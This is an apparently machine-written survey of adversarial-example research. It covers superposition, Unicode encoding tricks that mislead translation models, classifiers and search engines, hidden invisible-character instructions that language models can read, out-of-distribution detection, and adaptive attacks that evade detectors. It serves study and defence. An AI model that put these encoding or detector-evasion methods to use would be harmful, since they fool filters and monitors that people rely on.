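In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores features. A layer with 20 units can represent only 20 features if each feature's direction must be at right angles to all the others. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can represent many more by letting their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition.

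The drawback is interference, which means that activating one feature also slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it. Suppose 50 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the feature for "dog". Activating one of them by 0.1 adds 0.01 to "dog", and the network can learn to ignore anything below, for example, 0.2. Activating all 50 by 0.1 adds 0.5, which is well above that threshold. Under P, so many unrelated features rarely interfere in the same direction at once, so training puts little pressure on the network to prevent it. An attacker can cause this interference deliberately at every layer.

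To test this, Gorton and Lewis used a toy network that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. It compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. The network stores more features in superposition when features are rarer in the training data, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features occurred. They trained 30 networks and attacked each with perturbations 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

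Changing the frequency of features also changes the networks' test data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, make the effect look smaller than it is. They also reversed the experiment by training the toy networks on adversarial inputs. This lowered both vulnerability and superposition, and roughly halved the average interference between features. These networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters as well as their number.

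The evidence from a real network is less direct, because nobody can list all its features and count the overlaps. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a layer's values from a small number of active features, on versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that differed in how strongly they were trained against attacks. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the values more accurately for more robust versions. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for it. Another possible explanation is that training against attacks makes a network discard information, which would leave less to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

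They also counted the active features that an autoencoder found for clean and attacked images. In the last stage of ResNet18, the average was 126 for clean images, 128 after the fast gradient sign method and 351 after PGD. This fits the idea that a strong attack works by activating many interfering features. But the attacked images may also produce values inside the network that are out-of-distribution for the autoencoder, and the extra features could appear because it represents those values badly.

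### Telling the accounts apart

Most of these accounts are compatible because they describe different things. The formula from Ford and colleagues gives the distance to the nearest error, whatever causes the error. The fragile-features account describes what the perturbation contains, and superposition may be one reason features are fragile. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelled images taught a new network to classify clean ones because the perturbations contained interfering combinations of useful parts of the old network. An image altered in this way can lie both off the data manifold and inside an oversized confident region.

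The accounts conflict over whether a perturbation contains evidence for the class it produces. If an attack exploits blind spots in one network's weights, a new network trained on the relabelled images should do no better than chance on clean images, and the attack should rarely transfer to other networks. If the attack exploits fragile features that most networks learn from P, the new network should do well on clean images and the attack should transfer often. Repeating the relabelling experiment for many kinds of attack would show how common each case is.

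Adding training data from P would test the distinction between errors on and off the manifold. If Stutz and colleagues are right, errors on the manifold should become rarer, while small pixel perturbations should still fool the model about as often as before. A large drop in both error rates would suggest that the two kinds of error are less separate than their account implies.

Salvatore and colleagues object that fragile features alone cannot explain why robust networks have confident regions that are smaller in so many directions. To test whether this shrinkage causes robustness, researchers would have to shrink the regions without training against attacks, and measure the result in a way that does not depend on starting from static. If robust accuracy did not rise, the number of dimensions would be a symptom of vulnerability and not its cause. A similar test of superposition would change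 how much features overlap in a real network without changing its data. Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing this when they published their results in August 2025.

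## How do unusual text encodings mislead a model?

An altered photograph has different pixels from the original, even if people can't see the difference, but two pieces of text can have identical pixels on a screen and still be different inputs to a language model. The model normally receives numbers computed from the characters' stored codes, not an image of the text, and many different sequences of codes can produce the same image.

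### From screen to model

Unicode assigns each character a number called a code point, and a font supplies the shape that the reader sees, called a glyph. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look identical in most fonts, but their code points are U+0061 and U+0430, written in base 16. UTF-8, the usual encoding, stores each code point as one to four bytes. It uses one byte for the Latin letter and two for the Cyrillic letter.

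Next, a tokeniser groups the bytes into tokens, each with its own number. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. Their developers start with single bytes, find the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text, make it a new token, and repeat until the vocabulary is large enough. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words are split into several. A token can also be part of a character. *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (2024) gives the example of token 19526 in the tokeniser of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. This token stands for the bytes E4 BD, the first two of the three bytes in the Chinese character 你.

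Finally, the model uses each token's number to look up a vector, the list of numbers from which all its later calculations start. The table below shows how GPT-2's tokeniser processes the word "cat", first in Latin letters and then with a Cyrillic letter in the middle.

| Stage | All Latin | Cyrillic "а" |
|---|---|---|
| Glyphs | cat | cаt |
| Code points | U+0063, U+0061, U+0074 | U+0063, U+0430, U+0074 |
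| Bytes | 63 61 74 | 63 D0 B0 74 |
| Tokens | "cat" | "c", "а", "t" |
| Token numbers | 9246 | 66, 16142, 83 |

The two versions have no token in common, so the model starts from different vectors. What the model learned about token 9246 helps with the second version only if it has also learned to connect these three tokens with the word.

### Four kinds of change

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied changes to the encoding that leave the displayed text the same or almost the same. They distinguish four classes:

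- Invisible characters have no glyph and take up no space.
- Look-alikes, or homoglyphs, replace a character with another that has the same or nearly the same glyph.
- Reordering uses control characters meant for mixing left-to-right and right-to-left scripts. The codes are stored in one order and displayed in another.
- Deletion adds extra characters together with control characters that erase them from the display.

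Some of these tricks were already known. *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) tested invisible characters against commercial text services and described a 2018 phishing campaign that used such characters to get malicious links past Microsoft's email protection.

Boucher and colleagues tested five open-source models and three commercial services on translation, toxic comment detection, sentiment analysis, finding names in text, and judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. They assumed an attacker who sees only the system's output, and they allowed up to five encoding changes per text. For most tests, they started with 32 random placements of these changes, then combined placements and kept those that did more damage, for at most ten rounds.

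For translation, they measured the damage with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. The table shows their example, "And I think about my father", translated into French by a Facebook model.

| Invisible characters added | BLEU | French output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Correct |
| 1 | 19.3 | Mentions the father, but adds a phrase about the end of a race |
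| 2 | 12.4 | A sentence about worrying over body fat |
| 3 | 1.9 | A sentence about a person's soul |
| 4 | 1.9 | Mostly the word "parent", repeated |
| 5 | 0.9 | Mostly the word "Et", repeated |

The error in the output with two changes arises because an invisible character splits "father" into "fat" and "her", and the model translated "fat". This is only one example, but the average score over 500 sentences also fell as the number of changes grew. The counts are not directly comparable between classes, because an invisible-character change adds one character, a look-alike replaces one, a deletion adds two, and a reordering adds ten.

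The classifiers also made confident errors. One model gave a 99.8% probability that a pair of sentences was contradictory, but only 0.3% for a version that looked the same. Another set of attacks targeted each possible answer in turn, including the correct one, so about a third of the attempts on sentence pairs should succeed without any changes. With five changes, up to 80.0% succeeded on this task, 90.2% on finding names and 79.2% on sentiment. Hiding the model's probabilities from the attacker hardly helped, since 79.6% of attempts on sentence pairs still succeeded with labels alone.

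Invisible characters had no effect on the models for toxic comment detection, named entity recognition and sentiment analysis. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these models' tokenisers discard such characters or that the training data included them. The other three classes of attack still worked on these models. Attacks also transferred between commercial services, as they do for images. Texts computed to disrupt Google Translate lowered the quality of Microsoft's translations, and vice versa.

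### Hiding pages from search engines

A search engine can fail in the same way even without machine learning, because it compares encoded text. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues describe in *Boosting Big Brother* (2023) how someone spreading disinformation could exploit this. The attacker publishes pages that contain an unusual encoding of a drug's name, then posts the same encoding on social media. People who copy the name from the post into a search engine find mainly the attacker's pages, while people who type the name find ordinary ones.

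To test this, the researchers published altered copies of articles from Simple Wikipedia and waited for Google and Bing to index them. They also tested Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, on the whole encyclopedia. The first three rows of the table show how often an ordinary query failed to find the altered page. The last two show how much the sources cited by two chatbots changed when the researchers altered the question. All figures are relative to unaltered text. Where a figure is a range, it covers several characters of the same class.

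| System | Look-alikes | Reordering | Deletion | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 100% | 100% | 96–100% | 1–100% |
| Bing | 98% | 77% | 58–69% | 98% |
| Elasticsearch | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Bing chatbot (GPT-4) | 93% | 100% | 33–35% | 18–27% |
| Google Bard | 100% | 100% | 36–40% | 23–37% |

Google's range is wide because it ignored two of the three invisible characters tested, which gave it a partial defence. The samples for Google and Bing were small. Even after a year, Google had not indexed all the pages, and Bing had indexed fewer.

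The attack must both hide a page and let an altered query find it. On Google, altered queries worked well with look-alike characters and reordering. On Bing, they generally found their pages less reliably than ordinary queries found ordinary pages, so the attack there seems better suited to hiding information than to promoting it.

Programming tools had the same weakness. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) describes source code that looks harmless to a human reviewer but does something else when compiled, because control characters change the order in which the code is displayed. After a 99-day disclosure process, developers patched dozens of compilers, code editors and repositories.

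### Why rare encodings are hard for a model

A model also learns little about unusual encodings during training. The gradient changes a token's vector in the input table only when that token appears in the input, so the vector of a token that never appears gains no information about the token's meaning.

Some tokens can mislead a model because developers often build the tokeniser from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string may be frequent enough in the first to become a token but almost absent from the second. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) calls these glitch tokens, which make a model produce erratic or incoherent output. The best-known example is SolidGoldMagikarp, which Rumbelow and Watkins described in 2023. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls such tokens under-trained and develops automatic ways to find them.

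Later methods look for different symptoms of glitch tokens. According to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), GlitchHunter looks for clusters of suspicious vectors, GlitchProber for unusual values in the middle layers, and GlitchMiner for tokens that leave the model very uncertain about its prediction. The study that introduced GlitchHunter covered seven models and 182,517 tokens. *GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs a model without changing its weights by splitting the text around a glitch token differently.

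Under-trained tokens can't explain the "cat" example, however. "c", "а" and "t" are all common, and a model trained on Russian text has seen the Cyrillic letter many times, but it has rarely seen this sequence, in which a Cyrillic letter appears inside an English word. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) compared the same sentences in Latin and Cyrillic script and found that the number of tokens produced by the tokeniser of Google's Gemma models differed by only one or two on average. Ordinary Cyrillic text is therefore not a problem in itself.

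Such mixtures occur in P, for example in spam or through typing errors, so they need not lie outside its support. But there are far too many for training data to include them all. If every letter of a ten-letter word has one look-alike, the word can be written in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and only one of them is common. Adding invisible characters can increase that number without limit. Errors on the rare versions hardly affect the average loss that training minimises, or the score on a test set drawn from P. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) similarly attributes a text classifier's errors to look-alikes that turned common tokens into rare or unknown ones.

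### What has changed in current models

Rare sequences harm recent models less than this explanation might suggest. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changed only how text was divided into tokens, for example by splitting "cat" into "c" and "at", using divisions that did not appear in the models' training. On 20 benchmarks, models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their performance with random divisions and 90.8% with one token per character. Models without instruction training also captured the meaning, but they treated the text as misspelled, imitated the supposed mistakes and drifted into nonsense.

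*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) attributes this ability to an internal process that recovers whole words from their characters. The extent of the ability depends on the language. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) notes that the tokeniser of Alibaba's Qwen models already splits Tamil, Bengali and several other languages almost into single characters, which leaves hardly any other division to test.

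Changing the characters themselves does more damage. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted invisible characters after every character of school-level maths problems, as a possible way to stop people from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character after each original character, and to 2.2% with three. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell less, from 94.4% to 88.5% with one and 70.6% with three.

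Inserted characters break words into single letters and also add noise, and their other tests help separate these two effects. When Qwen3-30B answered without its longer reasoning mode, splitting the words without adding noise lowered its accuracy from 94.1% to 91.4%. Adding one invisible character after every letter lowered it to 43.4%, so most of the loss came from the noise. An instruction to remove the noise raised accuracy to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%, so the model could read the altered text better than it did by default.

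In 2021, Boucher and colleagues searched for the most harmful positions and found that three characters could ruin a translation. Zhuo and colleagues instead inserted invisible characters at fixed intervals, and some newer models still solved most maths problems with hundreds of these characters in them. The difference in method makes the newer models look better by comparison. Zhuo and colleagues measured accuracy under heavy noise, not robust accuracy, and a search might find a few changes that do more harm.

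*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chat models recognise many look-alike characters in exam questions and restore the originals, but fail to recognise others that people can read easily. The tokeniser also affects how well a model handles altered text. *TokSuite* (2025) compared 14 language models that differed only in their tokenisers. Models that work directly on bytes were more robust to noise in multilingual text, though one English-only tokeniser did better than larger multilingual ones on some changes.

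A model that can read an unusual encoding may still respond to it unsafely, because safety training may cover fewer forms of input than pretraining does. A model may also read text that its user cannot see. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five leading models on instructions written in invisible characters and found that the models could read some of the instructions, especially with tools or hints.

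### Four remedies and what they cost

A developer can process the text before it reaches the tokeniser, most simply with Unicode normalisation, which replaces different codes that Unicode treats as the same character with one agreed code. *Data interference* (2025) explains that Unicode defines two kinds of equivalence. Under canonical equivalence, "é" as a single code point is the same as "e" followed by a separate accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and also merges, for example, the wide Latin letters used in East Asian text with ordinary ones.

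Neither canonical nor compatibility normalisation changes the Cyrillic letter in "cаt", because Unicode treats Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" as different characters that look alike. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) lists 36,066 possible substitutions between characters from different scripts and only 2,645 compatibility pairs, which gives an idea of how much normalisation misses. Canonical normalisation does little harm to ordinary text, but compatibility normalisation can change its meaning, for example by turning 2² into 22.

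A program can merge look-alike letters across scripts by using the Unicode Consortium's lists of characters that people may confuse. Replacing the Cyrillic letter in "cаt" with the Latin one restores token 9246, but the same replacement damages genuine Russian. It puts two Latin letters into the Cyrillic word "мама" (mum), creating the kind of rare mixture it was supposed to remove. It would also turn "сор" (litter) into the English word "cop".

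Converting whole Russian texts to Latin letters would avoid the mixtures, but *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) found that writing Cyrillic text in Latin letters increased the number of tokens with five of six modern tokenisers, by 9.5% to 19.0% for Llama 4. These tokenisers have learned common Cyrillic sequences, which the conversion removes. A program could instead replace letters only in words that mix scripts. This leaves "мама" unchanged and repairs "cаt", but it misses words written entirely in look-alikes and may alter legitimate mixtures such as brand names or mathematical symbols.

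Developers can counter the other three classes by removing invisible characters, applying deletions, and putting reordered text back into the order in which people read it. These steps don't change "cаt", which contains no control characters. They do little harm to English text, but other languages need some of these characters. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which tested all four classes of change on GPT models reading source code, explains that one invisible character keeps apart two letters that would otherwise join. Persian spelling uses it inside words. Another joins several emoji into one, so removing it splits a picture of a family into separate people. In Hebrew and Arabic, a program that stores every line in left-to-right display order would reverse the letters of ordinary words.

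The most general remedy is to give the model the text as a person would see it. Boucher and colleagues applied the control characters, drew the text as an image, and read the image with Tesseract, an optical character recognition (OCR) program. They then gave the resulting text to the translation model. This stopped all attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used look-alikes. An OCR program set to read English would turn "cаt" into "cat" because the image doesn't contain the Cyrillic character code.

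Using OCR lowered the BLEU score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%, because OCR sometimes misreads them, and it required extra computation. Boucher and colleagues had also tuned Tesseract to the font they used. Multilingual text is harder because an image does not preserve the underlying character codes, which are sometimes needed to identify the letters. A picture of "сор" alone does not show whether the word is Russian or English, so the program must infer the language from context. Attackers can also target the OCR program itself. *Invisible Threats* (2023) showed that someone who tampers with its training can make it add invisible characters to its output when an image contains a certain pattern.

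As a milder option, *Boosting Big Brother* suggests that search engines could highlight suspicious characters in the search box or display a warning. This leaves legitimate text unchanged, but depends on users noticing and understanding the warning.

### Why preprocessing helps more with text than with images

Preprocessing can give a stronger guarantee for text than for small pixel perturbations. Suppose a program removes every invisible character before the text reaches the model. Two strings that differ only in their invisible characters then become the same input, so the model must give them the same answer. This guarantee requires no retraining and covers strings that no attacker has tried yet. The answer may still be wrong, but an attacker can't change it by inserting invisible characters.

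No useful program can do the same for all small changes to an image. Suppose a program g gave the same output for any two images whose pixels differ by at most one brightness step. A long series of such steps can turn a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog. The output of g would stay the same at each step, so it would be the same for the cat and the dog, and likewise for every other image.

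Invisible characters avoid this problem because strings can be grouped by what remains after removing them, and no series of insertions turns "cat" into "dog". Look-alikes fall between the two cases. Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" can share a group without much trouble in English text, but similarity between glyphs is a matter of degree. In many fonts, a capital "I" looks like a small "l", and "rn" looks like "m". A table that merged all such pairs would also merge "corn" with "com" and "burn" with "bum", so its designer has to decide how similar two glyphs must be, and an attacker can use the pairs left out.

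## Can a detector supply the missing warning?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector does not change the classifier's answer, but it lets the system withhold that answer when the detector flags the input as unlike the training data. This makes up for the classifier's misplaced confidence only if the detector flags the inputs that cause errors.

### Scores and how researchers compare them

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. Variants use the largest logit or measure how evenly the softmax spreads probability over the classes.

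A second kind of score uses distance between features, the values in the network's last hidden layer. For each class c, the developer computes the average feature vector μ_c of the training images, along with a matrix Σ that describes how much features usually vary around these averages. For an input with feature vector e, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

minimum over classes c of (e − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)ᵀ.

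The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each difference according to how much that feature usually varies. If the features vary independently, a difference of 4 adds 16 to the total for a feature with variance 1, but only 1 for a feature with variance 16.

Likelihood scores need another model, a generative model, to estimate the density p(x), which is roughly how much probability P puts near x.

Researchers usually report two measures of a detector's quality. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random in-distribution input as more familiar than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The false-positive rate at 95%, or FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

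A detector's AUROC can sound better than its FPR95. Suppose ten of 20 familiar images have a confidence of 0.99, nine have 0.80 and one has 0.50, while four of ten unfamiliar images have 0.90 and six have 0.40. A threshold of 0.80 accepts 19 of the familiar images, or 95%. It also accepts the four unfamiliar images at 0.90, so the detector misses 40% of the unfamiliar images, which is its FPR95. The AUROC is the share of the 200 pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image in which the familiar one has the higher confidence. This is true of 40 of the 80 pairs that include an unfamiliar image at 0.90, and of all 120 others, so the AUROC is 160/200, or 0.80.

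### What the scores measure instead

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that scores taken from a classifier do not measure whether an input comes from P. Low confidence means the classifier cannot easily choose between the known labels. A large feature distance means the input differs from the training images in features the classifier has learned to use. An input from a new distribution may produce neither low confidence nor a large feature distance.

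Researchers trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images of these classes correctly. It could do this without learning any feature that separates cats from dogs. When the researchers showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence also failed as a detector in a similar experiment, in which a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

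Familiar images can also get low scores. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier's confidence is low. When Li and colleagues used scores based on the logits to distinguish these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

They then tested 14 models on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar images: new object classes, textures, and plants and animals. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, detectors using confidence missed an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones (the FPR95), and those using the three other logit-based scores missed more than 60% on average.

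To test how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar examples, but even with them the classifier could not fully separate the harder sets from the familiar images. Choosing the feature directions that best separated one unfamiliar set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average, but made detection worse on other sets. A nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the remaining error irreducible for any method based on features.

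A high FPR95 is not always a fault. One test gave sentence pairs from image captions to BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The detectors accepted at least 95% of these pairs, but the pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so the model may well have been right to answer. Li and colleagues make the related point that developers often want a model to work on slightly different inputs, not just flag them.

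### Ensembles, outlier examples and larger models

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose disagreement can serve as a warning. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects uncertainty about the model's parameters, which shrinks as training data grows. With unlimited data from P, the disagreement would disappear, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. To illustrate this, they replaced the last layer of a network with a range of plausible layers and increased the amount of training data. The range narrowed, and detection worsened toward the level of a single model.

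However, the experiment did not include an ensemble of whole networks, so it does not show that large ensembles lose their value as data grows. Data from P can determine the parameters of one linear layer, but two deep networks that agree on every input from P may still disagree elsewhere. Still, nothing guarantees that an ensemble's members will disagree on a particular unfamiliar input.

Outlier exposure works like the noise training described earlier, but uses unfamiliar photographs instead of noise. In tests by Li and colleagues, it improved detection on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which differ greatly from the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on corrupted or otherwise shifted images of the known classes, which the network should still have recognised.

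An extra "unknown" class also depends on the examples chosen for it. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". The network then put bottles and cans in the unknown class, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to the known classes.

Larger models trained on more varied data do better. With confidence as the score, the FPR95 on new object classes fell from 83.2% for ResNet-18 to 56.2% for the largest vision transformer tested, which was trained on images from across the internet. Even for that model, the linear classifier trained on both kinds of image was more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. Some of the improvement in other models occurred because several of them had seen the supposedly new classes in an earlier stage of training.

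### Why a perfect density would not settle the matter

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed that a generative model's likelihood alone could not identify the training set or inputs like it, even though such a model estimates p(x) directly and so seems better suited to the task. In the best-known case, recounted in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to house numbers from SVHN than to the photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that this would happen for one kind of generative model whatever its parameter values.

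*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simpler images tended to get higher likelihoods, whatever they showed. A score that corrected for complexity made the models effective detectors in tests on 12 datasets.

Better models of P would not fully solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input comes from some other distribution depends on the ratio

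p(x | other distribution) / p(x),

and p(x) supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example with single numbers, in which P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other distribution has the same shape but a mean of 2. The true density under P is the same at −2 and 2, so a perfect density model gives them the same score. Yet 2 is the most likely value under the other distribution, about 3,000 times as likely there as −2. The AUROC of the perfect density works out at 0.855, while the ratio achieves 0.921. A badly wrong model of P, with its mean shifted far to the left, also gets close to 0.921, because it ranks larger numbers as less familiar.

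Density also depends on how the data is represented. If a number u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every value has the same density. If its square is stored instead, the density at u = 0.1 is nine times that at u = 0.9, although the underlying inputs are the same.

Another problem is that, in high dimensions, samples from P may almost never fall near the point of highest density. For example, the density of 3,072 independent standard normal values is highest where all of them are zero, but a typical sample is about √3,072, or 55, away from that point, and practically no samples lie near it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is typical of training inputs, so that an unusually high likelihood also counts as suspicious. The test detected unfamiliar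 data in several of the earlier problem cases.

Li and colleagues reply that typicality depends on what one measures. In the example, the all-zero point has a very unusual length, but the average of its 3,072 values is zero, which is typical. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and an attacker can look for inputs that differ in other ways.

### Can a detector be learned from P alone?

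Defenders of OOD detection point to its results in practice. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, used all of a classifier's softmax probabilities instead of only the largest. They trained an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, on the probabilities for held-out familiar images. They reported better detection than existing methods, and further improvement when they trained a second classifier with photographs of food as examples of unfamiliar input. In their view, a detector trained on one kind of unfamiliar image generalises well to others.

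This conflicts with the hamster example less than it seems to. Photographs of food may help a detector recognise textures or house numbers as unfamiliar, but telling a new animal from a known one requires finer distinctions. How well a detector generalises depends on which unfamiliar inputs it meets, and an attacker can choose inputs that are hard to detect.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) studies which assumptions make detection possible by extending the standard theory of learning from samples to test inputs from unknown classes. It proves several impossibility theorems, but finds that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. It also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical settings.

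The two normal distributions in the example can produce the same numbers, so even a detector built from their exact densities could not exceed an AUROC of 0.921. A detector trained only on P also has no information about whether the other distribution lies to the right or left of P.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the earlier theory highly pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the required size may vary. They show that several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform definition, and they provide learning algorithms for the cases where detection is possible. Neither paper shows that a detector can work without any restriction on the unfamiliar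 inputs.

### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker can search for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers this way, and all ten failed. Even against a strong attack that ignored the detector, six were much less effective than researchers had believed.

One detector was a second neural network trained to separate clean digits from altered ones. It recognised altered digits with 98% accuracy when the attacker did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and detector into one function with an extra class for "detected", and searched for images that this function would label as the wrong digit rather than as "detected". They succeeded every time, and the average Euclidean length of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

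Another detector compared an image's features with those of training images that had the same label. On CIFAR-10 it failed even without an attack designed to evade it, because it rated 80% of the altered images as more similar to the training images than their originals were.

The most effective detector ran the network 30 times with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, and flagged images whose predictions varied too much. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of images from an attacker who did not know about it, and still caught 60% from a first attack adapted to it. Carlini and Wagner then searched for changes that fooled many randomly altered copies of the network at once, and this succeeded 98% of the time. The changes had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but people still could not see them. Researchers who had stopped after the first adapted attack would have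 greatly overestimated the detector.

An attacker doesn't need the detector's exact parameters. Changes computed for a substitute network worked on the real one 90% of the time against the dropout detector on digits, or 98% if they were 15% larger. Carlini and Wagner conclude that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. The earlier finding that small perturbations usually leave the data manifold does not give the defender a reliable test, because the attacker can search for perturbations that the test accepts.

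### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason to expect such failures. A classifier with a detector that may reject inputs is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

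If the original system accepts an input, the new classifier returns the system's label. If the system rejects the input, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and returns the label the system gives that image.

To see why this works, let z be an altered image within ε/2 of x. The search covers every image within ε/2 of z. That includes x, which the system accepts, so the search always finds an accepted image. By the triangle inequality, every image in the search is also within ε of x. The original system is robust at that distance, so it correctly labels any of these images that it accepts. For one pixel with ε = 8, the clean value might be 100 and the attacker's value 104. The search then covers values from 100 to 108, all within 8 of the original.

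This classifier is far too slow to use, because it would have to check up to 9 to the power of 3,072 images for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and a search radius of four brightness steps. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and the available evidence suggests that robustness is limited by data more than by computing power. Tramèr therefore argues that a claim of robust detection at ε deserves as much scrutiny as a claim of robust classification at ε/2.

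He applied this to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector supposedly achieved 75% robust accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, which would imply a classifier with the same accuracy at 1.45, where the best known result was 30%. Another paper reported robust detection on handwritten digits under changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could turn one digit into another within that limit, so the attacks in that paper must have been too weak.

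The theorem does not prove any of these claims false, since a detector could be a real breakthrough. The reduction also works in reverse, so a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε. Two defences with mathematical proofs of robustness fit this relation closely. A classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separate detector had 37% at 8/255. Allowing rejection therefore roughly doubles the size of the changes covered. The theorem covers only altered versions of images from P, not fooling images that resemble nothing in the training set.

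### Testing a batch instead of one input

A detector can avoid this difficulty if it only has to flag whether a batch of inputs contains an attack, without identifying which inputs were altered. Suppose a score averages 0 on clean inputs and 0.5 on adversarial ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold that raises a false alarm on 5% of individual clean inputs catches only about 13% of adversarial inputs. The average score of 50 independent inputs has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a test on this average with the same false-alarm rate catches 97% of fully adversarial batches. It catches only about 10% of batches in which five of the 50 inputs are adversarial.

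Earlier batch tests mostly compared average features, and Carlini and Wagner found one such test ineffective. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how widely a batch's features are spread and how much each image's features change when random noise is added. To set the threshold, it pools the batch with clean reference images, splits the pool at random many times, and records how large the difference between the two groups becomes by chance. This limits false alarms to 5%, provided that a clean batch comes from the same distribution as the reference images.

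USAD detected every batch when batches held only ten images, all altered by ordinary PGD within 4/255. An earlier method based on average features detected 29% of the batches, and the best combination of such methods detected 75%.

Zhou and colleagues also adapted PGD to their detector, changing it to raise the classifier's loss and lower the detector's score at the same time. Detection fell to 82% for batches of ten, but was 99.8% for batches of 20 and 100% for batches of 30 or more. With the score based on spread alone, detection fell from 100% to 19% for batches of ten. Another adapted attack, which searched for the smallest possible changes, reduced USAD's detection rate to 45% even with 50 images. A detector that judged images one at a time caught none of the images from a corresponding attack adapted to it. The batch test is therefore better than that detector, but its success depends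 heavily on the attack, and the dropout example shows how much a better search can change the result.

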